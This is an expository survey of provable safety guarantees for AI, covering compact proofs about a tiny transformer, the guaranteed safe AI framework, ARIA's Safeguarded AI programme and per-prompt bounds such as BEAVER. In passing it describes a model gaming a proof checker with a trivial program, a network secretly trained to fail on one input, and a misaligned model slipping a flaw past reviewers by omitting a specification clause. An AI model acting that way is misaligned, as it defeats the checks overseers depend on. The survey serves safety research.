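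| Numbers in the sequence | Operations, enumeration | Operations, cubic proof | Estimated accuracy | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 99.9% (exact) | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 99.9% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 99.5% | 88.4% |

There are about 10^36 possible sequences of 20 numbers, and checking them all would take about 2^70 times as much compute as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

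I think this is the study's strongest result for the larger question, because it removes the exponential growth with context length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and context, v³k² is about 1.3 × 10^20, which is well within reach of present computers. GPT-2 is not a network of this kind, and nobody has a comparable convexity argument for its twelve layers. Still, the example shows that a proof can cover an enormous number of prompts without being enormously long.

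### One case in numbers

Computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size is still heavy when the vocabulary is large, so Gross and colleagues looked for proofs whose computation grows more slowly. Gross says in the interview that he set a limit on computation, such as the square of the vocabulary size, and then asked which distinctions between cases he could make within it.

A budget of v² is too small to check every combination of maximum, last number and other number separately, but it allows a check that treats all sufficiently small numbers alike. According to slides from a talk on the work, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), this can work because the maximum has little effect on which numbers are bad to attend to.

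Rounded figures from the network that the team studied most closely show how such a check works. When all the attention goes to the maximum, the right answer typically leads every wrong one by at least 7 points. Attention to any other number can typically put a wrong answer ahead by about 43. Treat both figures as firm limits, allow another 2.5 points for the direct path, and ignore position. If the maximum gets a share a of the attention, the wrong answer's lead is at most

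−7a + 43(1 − a) + 2.5.

The right answer wins whenever this is negative. The maximum gets the smallest share when it appears once and the other three numbers are all as close to it as the case allows. If they are each g below it, then a = 1/(1 + 3/3.44^g):

| Gap g | Share of attention on the maximum | Greatest possible lead of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | +18.8 |
| 2 | 80% | +5.6 |
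| 3 | 93% | −1.1 |
| 4 | 98% | −3.5 |

A gap of 3 is enough, so for a maximum of 50, this one inequality certifies all 49^4 − 48^4 = 456,385 sequences in which every other number is either 50 or at most 47. If the same limits held for all 64 possible maximums, the inequality would certify 14,776,338 sequences, or 88% of the domain, without running the network on any of them. The remaining 12% contain a number one or two below the maximum and have to be counted as failures in the proof.

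In the real proofs, the necessary gap is usually between 1 and 5, and it varies with the maximum, the last number and how many numbers differ from the maximum. The obvious way to search for these gaps takes longer than enumeration, although Gross and colleagues think it would be easy to speed up. But the finished proof only has to list the gaps and check that they work.

The fixed allowance of 2.5 points hides another difficulty. The direct path's contribution depends on the last number and the wrong answer, while the copying contribution depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. Checking every combination of the three would again cost v³. Here is a small version with two of each, where positive numbers favour the wrong answer:

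| Wrong answer | Direct, last number A | Direct, last number B | Copying, maximum P | Copying, maximum Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | +4 | +6 | −8 | −9 |
| z | −6 | −4 | +1 | 0 |

The worst combination that can actually occur is 6 − 8 = −2, so the network is always right. A proof that takes less computation might add the worst direct entry, +6, to the worst copying entry, +1, and get +7. That bound is valid but useless, because it combines an entry for y with an entry for z, and no single wrong answer gets both.

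Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. It first averages the direct entries over the last number, which gives +5 for y and −5 for z. It then adds these averages to the copying entries for the same wrong answer, and the worst totals are 5 − 8 = −3 for y and −5 + 1 = −4 for z. Finally, it adds the most that any direct entry exceeds its average, which is 1. The bound is −3 + 1 = −2, which equals the true worst case, and computing it does not require checking all three variables together.

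The trick gives a valid bound for any tables, but the bound is good only if the direct entries vary little with the last number, as they do in the trained networks. The trick raises the average accuracy that the sub-cubic proof establishes from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

### Compressing the tables

Even building a table takes computation, since each one is a product of several matrices. The attention table has 4,096 entries, but it is very close to a rank-one matrix, in which every entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. A rank-one matrix of this size can be described with only 128 numbers. Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, gives the largest one a size of about 7,800 and the next largest a size of about 13.

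The main pattern is also easy to interpret. Its row numbers are almost all the same, so the last number hardly matters, and its column numbers rise steadily, so larger numbers get more attention. A proof can compute this part exactly and handle the rest by pessimal ablation, which assumes that the remainder always shifts attention towards the wrong number as much as it could.

In the closely studied network, the true shift is small. After the team removed the leading patterns, the remainder could change the comparison between two numbers by at most 1.85, while one step up in size adds about 7. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid.

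Another method takes less compute because it bounds how much the product's entries differ from the factors alone, without multiplying them. Suppose the row (1, −1) multiplies a matrix whose two rows are both (2, 0). The product is (0, 0), so its entries do not differ. The method takes the largest difference within each row of the matrix, which is 2, multiplies it by the absolute value of the corresponding entry, and adds the results to get a bound of 4. Using absolute values removes the cancellation between +1 and −1, and such losses compound when several matrices are multiplied in sequence.

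The main results for sequences of four numbers are as follows, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Growth of its cost | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | v^(k+1)·kd | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
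| Compressed attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Compressed attention and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
| Cheapest bounds on both | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

Shorter proofs generally establish less, though the loss is small at first. The cubic proof cuts the length by a factor of four million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof cuts the length by another factor of about 16 and weakens the guarantee by a further 25 points.

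The proofs in the last three rows save almost no computation on networks this small. Parts of their computation grow more slowly as networks get larger, but the v²d term remains in every row. That term comes from the copying table, which Gross and colleagues could not bound without multiplying it out. The network has to copy 64 different numbers through lists of only 32 values, so it can't copy them all perfectly. The team saw that the right entry is usually the largest in its row of the copying table, but they did not work out how the weights produce this pattern.

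### Whether understanding is what shortens the proof

Gross and colleagues try to measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers needed to describe every part that the proof treats as a black box. The final column of the table gives this count. Enumeration treats the entire network as a black box. It allows for any function that assigns 64 scores to each of 64^4 sequences, which has 64^5, or 2^30, free numbers. The cubic proof assumes the division into tables and leaves only their entries open. The five tables have 12,800 entries, which is consistent with the reported 2^14 after rounding.

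Shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, which supports the idea that understanding makes them short, but the measure is rough. Most of the drop in unexplained dimensions comes from knowing the architecture, which anyone can read from the network's code, rather than from discovering what training put into the weights. The shortest proofs still leave about 4,000 to 8,000 numbers unexplained in a network with 8,320 weights.

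A better test holds the proof strategy fixed and varies how well the explanation fits. Treating attention as a single pattern is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and the ratio between the sizes of the first and second patterns shows by how much. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the proved share of the true accuracy is about

0.44 + 0.0002 × ratio.

The ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. The proved share rises from about 54% at one standard deviation below the average to 59% at one above. So a more faithful explanation gives a modestly tighter bound for the same amount of computation. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation among networks in this experiment and 22% to 42% in the experiments with longer sequences.

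Pooling all the strategies reverses the relationship, so that proofs using more understanding give weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. People use more understanding to make a proof shorter, and a shorter proof discards more detail. Their explanation is plausible, since the bounds do improve with understanding within each class of proof, but the pooled results alone would not support the hypothesis.

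Researchers can also learn about the network from the proofs. When the team replaced every row of the direct table with the average row, the bound hardly changed, which shows that the direct path depends little on the last number. But Gross and colleagues concede that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight.

Using proofs to grade explanations has become a large part of the project's purpose. Gross told Filan that the work began as an effort to get proofs about networks and turned into a way of measuring understanding, because proofs are so hard to get. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising. Their verdict concerns how to choose between explanations, so it doesn't address whether anyone can prove that a language model is safe.

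### What the guarantee covers

The theorem states an average, but the proof calculates it by adding up groups of sequences, and the network is right on every sequence in a group that passes. The cubic proof therefore guarantees that the network is right on every one of about 16 million sequences, 95.3% of the domain.

Gross points out in the interview that the same grouping strategy can also give extra weight to some inputs, or prove that at most a certain number fail, although the bounds may become much worse.

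The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified. The average network gets about 13,400 sequences wrong, so it gets nearly all of the uncertified ones right, but the proof does not separate these from the real failures. If someone had trained one of these networks to fail on a single secret sequence, the proof would leave that sequence uncertified but would not distinguish it from the others. Such a proof would not be enough for a safety property that has to hold without exception.

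The task also suits the method unusually well. A short program can specify the right answer exactly, the order of the numbers does not matter, and a single number determines the answer. The network has one layer, and it uses only multiplication and addition except when it turns attention scores into shares. The convexity argument depends on that simplicity. Gross and colleagues expect the argument to apply to other tasks in which a network must retrieve one element from a sequence, but this class is much narrower than the range of tasks language models perform.

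The study leaves open whether the approach can scale to larger models, and argues that this depends largely on whether interpretability can. One practical obstacle is that people had to devise each kind of proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, describes a way to build proofs from features that a second network learns to extract. For a full language model that writes simple children's stories, the bounds were still too loose to establish anything.

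## The case for proving what a model produces instead of proving the model

Gross and colleagues shortened their proofs by studying the weights of very small networks. Other researchers propose leaving a language model's weights unexplained and proving properties of what it produces, such as a program, a plan, or a controller (a program that steers a machine). This is a central use of the guaranteed safe AI framework, which Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out in a position paper.

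Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for guarantees on the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The researchers want a comparable standard for AI. Above some level of capability, developers would have to show with numbers that a system is safe, and passing tests would not be enough.

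### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. "The system" means the AI together with the software and hardware around it, so a guarantee can rely on a simple safety device even when nobody understands the AI.

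Suppose a language model decides each minute whether to run the pump that drains a water tank. In the world model, inflow raises the water by any amount from 0 to 2 cm a minute, and a running pump lowers it by 3 cm. The specification requires the water never to reach 100 cm. Engineers add a monitor that leaves the decision to the language model while the water is below 90 cm and forces the pump on otherwise. If the water is below 90 cm, it will be below 92 cm a minute later, whatever the language model decides. If it is between 90 and 92 cm, the pump runs and the water falls by at least 1 cm. A tank that starts below 92 cm therefore stays below 92 cm.

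The proof covers every prompt the language model could receive, and it would hold even for a malicious model because it uses no facts about that model. But it does depend on the world model's assumptions. If a storm adds 5 cm a minute, the tank overflows even with the pump running. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during the drive whether those assumptions still hold, and a backup system that acts if they don't.

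The world model in this example bounds the inflow without predicting it, so it is an overapproximation of the kind Ammann defends. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by describing a set of things a person might do and proving the system safe for each. They also recommend specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define "pedestrian" exactly in terms of camera pixels.

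A guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 99.9% when the error rate per step is one in a million, but only 37% when it is one in a thousand.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to critics who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan needs only one course of action to work, while a guarantee has to cover every action the AI might take. The framework also needs a world model that people can inspect, and the AI's knowledge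 may be stored in weights that nobody can read.

### How strong the guarantee has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a formal proof that the system meets its specification for all inputs. They also accept a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct as the verifier gets more computing time. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, which includes these levels:

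| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 2 | Results on a standard set of tests |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that only runs the system |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | Such a search, with a formula for how much it has covered so far |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

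Under the framework, only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. For a language model, covering every input in the long run again means enumerating the prompts, and at level 8 the formula could correctly show that the search has covered almost none of them. The weaker guarantees therefore bring back the original problem when the proof is about the model itself, and level 9 requires the kind of argument from the weights that nobody has found for a large model. The framework is more useful when the proof is about something the model produced.

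Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim a year earlier in *Provably Safe Systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI" (AGI is AI that can do most things people can). As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal, every component would have its own proof, from sensors and memory chips upwards, and the proof for a larger system would build on the proofs for its parts. The proposal includes hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. Where possible, verified conventional software would replace neural networks, and AI would either write that software or extract it from a trained network.

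The near-term examples are much more modest: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time, and sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. An engineer could write a specification for each without defining harm, but proving that they meet it would not show that an AI is controllable in general.

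### One proof for every prompt

Software is the clearest case of proving the product. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person writes a specification.
2. A language model receives a prompt and returns a program, together with a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A checker goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the definition of the programming language.
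4. A gate releases the program if the checker accepts the proof, and discards it otherwise.

If a sound checker must accept each program before release, every released program meets the specification, whatever the prompt. Proving this doesn't require analyzing the prompts or the model's weights. The checker checks each program once, so the work per program doesn't grow with the number of possible prompts. The query bound for black-box verifiers still applies to claims about what the model writes, but this guarantee covers only the programs that are released.

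Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. The model finds the proof, and nobody has to trust the model because a checker verifies the result. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code.

Take the task that Gross and colleagues gave their networks, finding the largest of four whole numbers. A language model might return this program:

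```
m = a
if b > m: m = b
if c > m: m = c
if d > m: m = d
return m
```

The specification requires the result to be one of the four numbers and at least as large as each of them. The proof shows that after each line, m is the largest of the numbers read so far. This is true after the first line, when only a has been read. On the second line, if b is larger than m, then m becomes b, which is larger than a. Otherwise, m stays equal to a, which is at least as large as b. The same reasoning works for c and d, so the program meets the specification.

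This guarantee covers all whole numbers, not only the 64 that Gross and colleagues' networks could take as input. A network that makes mistakes can't have such a guarantee, whereas the gate rejects a faulty program. A confusing or malicious prompt may well lead the model to write a bad program, but not a valid proof that the program is correct.

The guarantee now depends heavily on the specification. Suppose the specification omits the first clause and requires only that none of the four numbers is larger than the result. A program that ignores its input and always returns the largest signed 64-bit integer, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, would pass. A model that has learned to get past the checker with the least effort might write that program. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks what people want in normal cases can stop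 doing so once a system optimises for it.

The checker also needs an accurate definition of the programming language. A program that returns −x when x is negative, and x otherwise, gives the absolute value of any whole number if numbers can be arbitrarily large. With 64-bit arithmetic that wraps around, it fails on one input, −2^63, because 2^63 is too large to store and the result wraps back to −2^63. The checker would catch this error if its definition of the language used the computer's arithmetic, but not if it used ideal whole numbers.

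People have proved much larger products correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 prevents programs on 64-bit Arm processors from learning information without authorisation. It had announced proofs of functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025 for the same processors. Under a published list of assumptions, the three proofs together establish that the kernel's code keeps programs isolated from one another, so an attack on an unimportant program can't spread to a critical one.

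The guarantee also applies to a language model that runs as a program on top of such a kernel. If the assumptions hold, no prompt can make the model read memory that the kernel denies it. The guarantee does not cover what the model does with the access it has.

### Conversation has no specification

The proof covers the released product, relative to the specification and whatever world model it assumes. A message the model sends along with its program has no guarantee. The response to the user's next request has none either, unless it also goes through a gate with its own specification.

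Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it would be hard to write a specification for a chatbot. They consider the requirement that it never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A dose of a common painkiller may be safe for one reader and dangerous for another with kidney disease, even if both typed the same question. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then a verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

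The paper's own examples vary widely in this respect. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the new program does what the old one did and lacks certain classes of security flaw, and the world model consists of limits on the inputs and on what an attacker can do. This is close to something a computer could check, although Dalrymple and colleagues warn that defining equivalence gets complicated when the two programs have very different structures. A computer could not check the example of a medical diagnosis agent, where the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body and its environment.

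The approach therefore works well for tasks in which someone can say exactly what a good output is, but it helps little with open conversation. A developer could avoid this limitation by not offering open conversation and letting people use a powerful model only through gates. That was the original plan of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research.

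### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59m and appointed David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, to direct it. ARIA wanted researchers to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper was meant to provide the kind of quantitative safety guarantee for AI that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. When ARIA (2024) opened the first call for proposals, worth £3.5m, its chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that a successful proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

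The programme had three parts. The first would build the mathematical languages and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, each proof would show that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. The second, on machine learning, would develop AI that could use these tools, and ARIA planned to give one organisation £18m to run it. The third would apply the results in safety-critical industries. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to ten teams for a first phase of applications and planned a second phase of £8.4m.

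ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in the autumn of 2025, shortly after applications for the £18m had closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18m was meant to pay for would soon arrive without it, and that he would more likely than not have selected no team. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop.

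ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications as well. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a different reason for this decision. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. But rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use technology can serve both good and harmful purposes). A safeguard on one model does not protect the public if people can chat with an equally capable model that lacks it.

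Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In May 2026, Ammann confirmed in a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18m would go into the tools. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead work on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and later moving on to hardware, energy, transport and other physical systems.

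Ammann's case for cybersecurity rests on an earlier American military research programme, HACMS. Its verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the work needed for the proofs grew steeply with the size of the system, and AI might change that. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once had their own wires but now run over the internet.

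He also expected AI companies to train models on the open-source tools. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can learn to satisfy only those tests, whereas a proof checker accepts code only if it is correct in all cases. Training on the tools would spread the method without any agreement between governments, but it would make models better at proving things, not necessarily safer.

ARIA offered three to six teams £2.5m to £3.5m each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and sought another team to attack the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*. By the autumn, ARIA was funding eight projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It has since opened a rolling call for more. Under the terms on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams work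 in eight-week cycles, and the attackers test each verified system.

ARIA has not yet announced a verified system from the eight projects or a report from the attackers. The programme is due to end in late 2027. For now, the evidence that product proofs withstand attack comes from HACMS, where people verified the components at great expense.

### Retreat or better use

The change is a retreat from the original plan for frontier models. In its original thesis, the programme aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable gatekeepers, but in the new one it does not expect that consensus to form in time. Without it, the most capable models will keep answering open-ended prompts that have no specification, and the programme cannot guarantee anything about what they write.

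But ARIA's reasons are about timing and politics. It cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing anyone to carry it out, so nobody had tried to build the full gatekeeper and failed. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether gatekeepers could work technically, but better evidence about whether they will be adopted, because a leading sponsor of the idea has concluded that developers and governments are unlikely to agree on it soon enough.

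The new plan is probably a better use of the same tools. A gatekeeper protects people only from the model behind it, while a verified firewall protects a power station from every model, including one that criminals have stolen or that a developer released without safeguards. The guarantee covers every input to the firewall instead of every prompt to a model. If the proof holds for every possible sequence of messages, it holds for any message an AI could write in response to any prompt. The plan also needs no cooperation from AI companies.

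The firewall protects only against what its specification forbids. If an employee gives a password to a persuasive chatbot, the attacker can use a route that the rules allow, and the firewall will correctly let the messages through. Verified software also cannot stop a model from helping someone make a weapon or talking a user into self-harm, because no verified component stands between the model and the harm.

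The method also doesn't fully remove the need for trustworthy AI. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to review carefully. In her plan, AI helps write those too. A misaligned model could then preserve a flaw without attacking the checker, by leaving out a clause that a tired reviewer of a long specification might not notice was missing. Ammann's open questions include how much help the programme can take from AI that may not be aligned or reliable, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

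## Bounds that cover one prompt, or a restricted set of prompts

A verified firewall limits the damage a language model can do, but it guarantees nothing about the model's replies. Some researchers prove guarantees about the replies themselves, even for models with tens of billions of weights, but these are much weaker than guarantees that cover every possible input. The narrowest cover a single prompt. Even that is a lot to prove, because the program running the model picks tokens at random, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10^165 possible 32-token replies.

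### One prompt and all its answers

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a program that bounds the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt has a required property. They first posted the work in December 2025 and have since revised it. The specification is an oracle, a deterministic program that reads a finished answer and passes or fails it. The probability of an answer s with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is

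μ(s) = P(t₁ | prompt) · P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · …

and the quantity to bound, P, is the sum of μ(s) over all finished answers that pass.

BEAVER arranges the answers in a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token. Running the model once on an unfinished answer (a forward pass) gives the probability of every possible next token, so one pass produces all the branches from that point. At any moment, some answers in the tree have passed, some have failed, and the rest are unresolved. The bounds are

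lower bound = total probability of the answers that passed

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the answers that failed.

The gap between them is the probability of everything unresolved. The bounds start at 0 and 1, and they remain valid after every step.

At each step, BEAVER works on the most probable unresolved answer. It stops when no unresolved answer has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes.

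Take a model with three tokens, A, B and an end marker, and an oracle that fails any answer containing a B. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Answer so far | A | B | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| AB | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, BEAVER needs four forward passes:

| Pass | Unfinished answer expanded | Finished answer found | Lower bound | Upper bound |
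|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty), probability 1 | (empty), 0.10, passes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A, 0.60 | A, 0.42, passes | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 3 | B, 0.30 | B, 0.24, fails | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 4 | AB, 0.12 | AB, 0.108, fails | 0.52 | 0.652 |

The most probable unresolved answer is now AA, at 0.06, so BEAVER stops. The probability that the model passes is between 0.52 and 0.652. BEAVER can find tighter bounds for an oracle like this one. Nothing that follows a B can remove it, so the program can fail every answer that begins with B or AB without expanding it. Two passes then give bounds of 0.52 and 0.58.

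No other order of expanding answers would reach the tolerance in fewer passes. An answer never becomes more probable as it gets longer, so any verifier that builds this tree must expand every unfinished answer whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. The probabilities of all unfinished answers of a given length add up to at most 1, so with a tolerance of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 answers of each length can exceed it. For answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes, however large the vocabulary or the model.

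### What BEAVER found in five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each task. Every prompt combined a request with adversarial instructions that pressed the model to misbehave:

- **Privacy.** The model sees five names with their email addresses, taken from the leaked Enron emails, and then a sixth name. Its answer, of at most 16 tokens, fails if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses.
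- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before an insecure line. Its answer, of at most 32 tokens, fails if a pattern-matching detector flags it.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke toxic text. Its answer, again of at most 32 tokens, fails if a classifier gives any opening part of it a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

They call a prompt risky if the upper bound on the model's chance of passing is below 90%, which means it fails more than 10% of the time, and safe if the lower bound is at least 90%. All other prompts are open. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

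| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The number of passes did not grow with the size of the model. On toxicity, the 70-billion-weight Llama needed an average of 511 passes per prompt and the smallest Qwen needed 560, although each pass through the larger model takes more computation. Each prompt took about two minutes on the two longer tasks.

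Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a baseline verifier that samples whole answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline, which used 4.4 times as many passes. On insecure code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many passes.

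The factor of 7.6 exaggerates the practical advantage, because ordinary testers don't need exact probabilities. If a model's answers were toxic at most 10% of the time, the probability of three toxic answers in a row would be at most one in 1,000. A tester who sees three in a row can therefore be very confident that the prompt is risky, after fewer than 100 forward passes. BEAVER is worth running for someone who needs certainty about a prompt or wants to show that it is safe.

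Wadhwa and colleagues also generalized from the verdicts to a larger set of prompts. They had drawn the 300 privacy prompts at random from 10,000, and they concluded from the number of risky ones, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in that set are risky for each of the five models. In their introduction they extend this figure to all three tasks, but their results give a minimum of 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity. The privacy contexts are all variations on a single template that tells the model to act as a tool for restoring damaged records, so the 42% describes only that set, and other kinds of attack might do better or worse.

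### When answers can vary

Certifying a prompt as safe is hardest when the model can phrase a good answer in many ways. Suppose the model has two equally likely choices for each of its first ten tokens. That gives 1,024 versions, each with a probability just under 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop there after 1,023 passes, and its bounds would still be 0 and 1.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A tree of possible outputs could not cover the chains, so they sampled 50 for each of ten prompts per task, treated each chain as part of the prompt, and bounded only the answer. On the toxicity task, 301 of the chains from the reasoning version of the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 included a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as safe for only one of these chains, because a refusal can continue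 in many ways.

A smaller tolerance leaves fewer prompts open, but each tenfold reduction requires five to seven times as many passes. On insecure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 for the smallest Qwen reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of passes from about 219 to 6,126. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers would make the search vastly larger. Their bounds also assume that the program picks tokens with exactly the model's probabilities (a temperature of 1), and they cover only prompts that BEAVER has processed.

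*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree, but only for harmful answers. The method compares the model's internal numbers on harmful and harmless answers, finds a direction that separates the two, and uses it to steer the search. Even if the steering works poorly, the probabilities of the harmful answers found add up to a valid lower bound on the probability of harm. This bound can show that a prompt is unsafe, but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma. It certified 20 of them as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

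An earlier tool, LLMCHECKER, uses model checking, a standard technique for verifying systems that move between a finite number of states. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat each partial answer to a prompt as a state. (This is Dennis Gross, not the Jason Gross who led the work on compact proofs.) At each step the tool keeps only the most likely tokens, for example as many as it takes to cover 90% of the probability, up to a maximum of three. It sends the remaining probability to an end state that it does not examine. A model checker then computes exactly how likely the truncated process is to reach, for example, a biased text.

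That figure is exact for the truncated process but only a lower bound for the real model. If the tool keeps 90% of the probability at each step, it covers 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the probability of answers ten tokens long. A result of zero would still leave about 65% unexamined. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens to save memory, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so its bounds stay valid for the full model.

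### Prompts close to a given prompt

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb also replaced words with synonyms and found that such small changes could significantly alter the results. A bound for one prompt therefore may not hold for a near copy. An attacker will look for near copies that make the model behave differently, so a local guarantee has to cover them too.

Trying them one by one soon becomes impossible. If an attacker may replace exactly m tokens in a prompt of n tokens, the number of altered prompts is

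C(n, m) · (v − 1)^m,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m positions out of n. For a full-length prompt to GPT-2, a second replacement raises the number from 51 million to 1.3 × 10^15, and a third raises it to 2.3 × 10^22. An attacker who adds 20 tokens at the end of a shorter prompt can choose from about 10^94 endings.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives an early way around this for attacks that add text to a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a second model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The procedure deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on the original prompt and every shortened version. If the filter labels any of them harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

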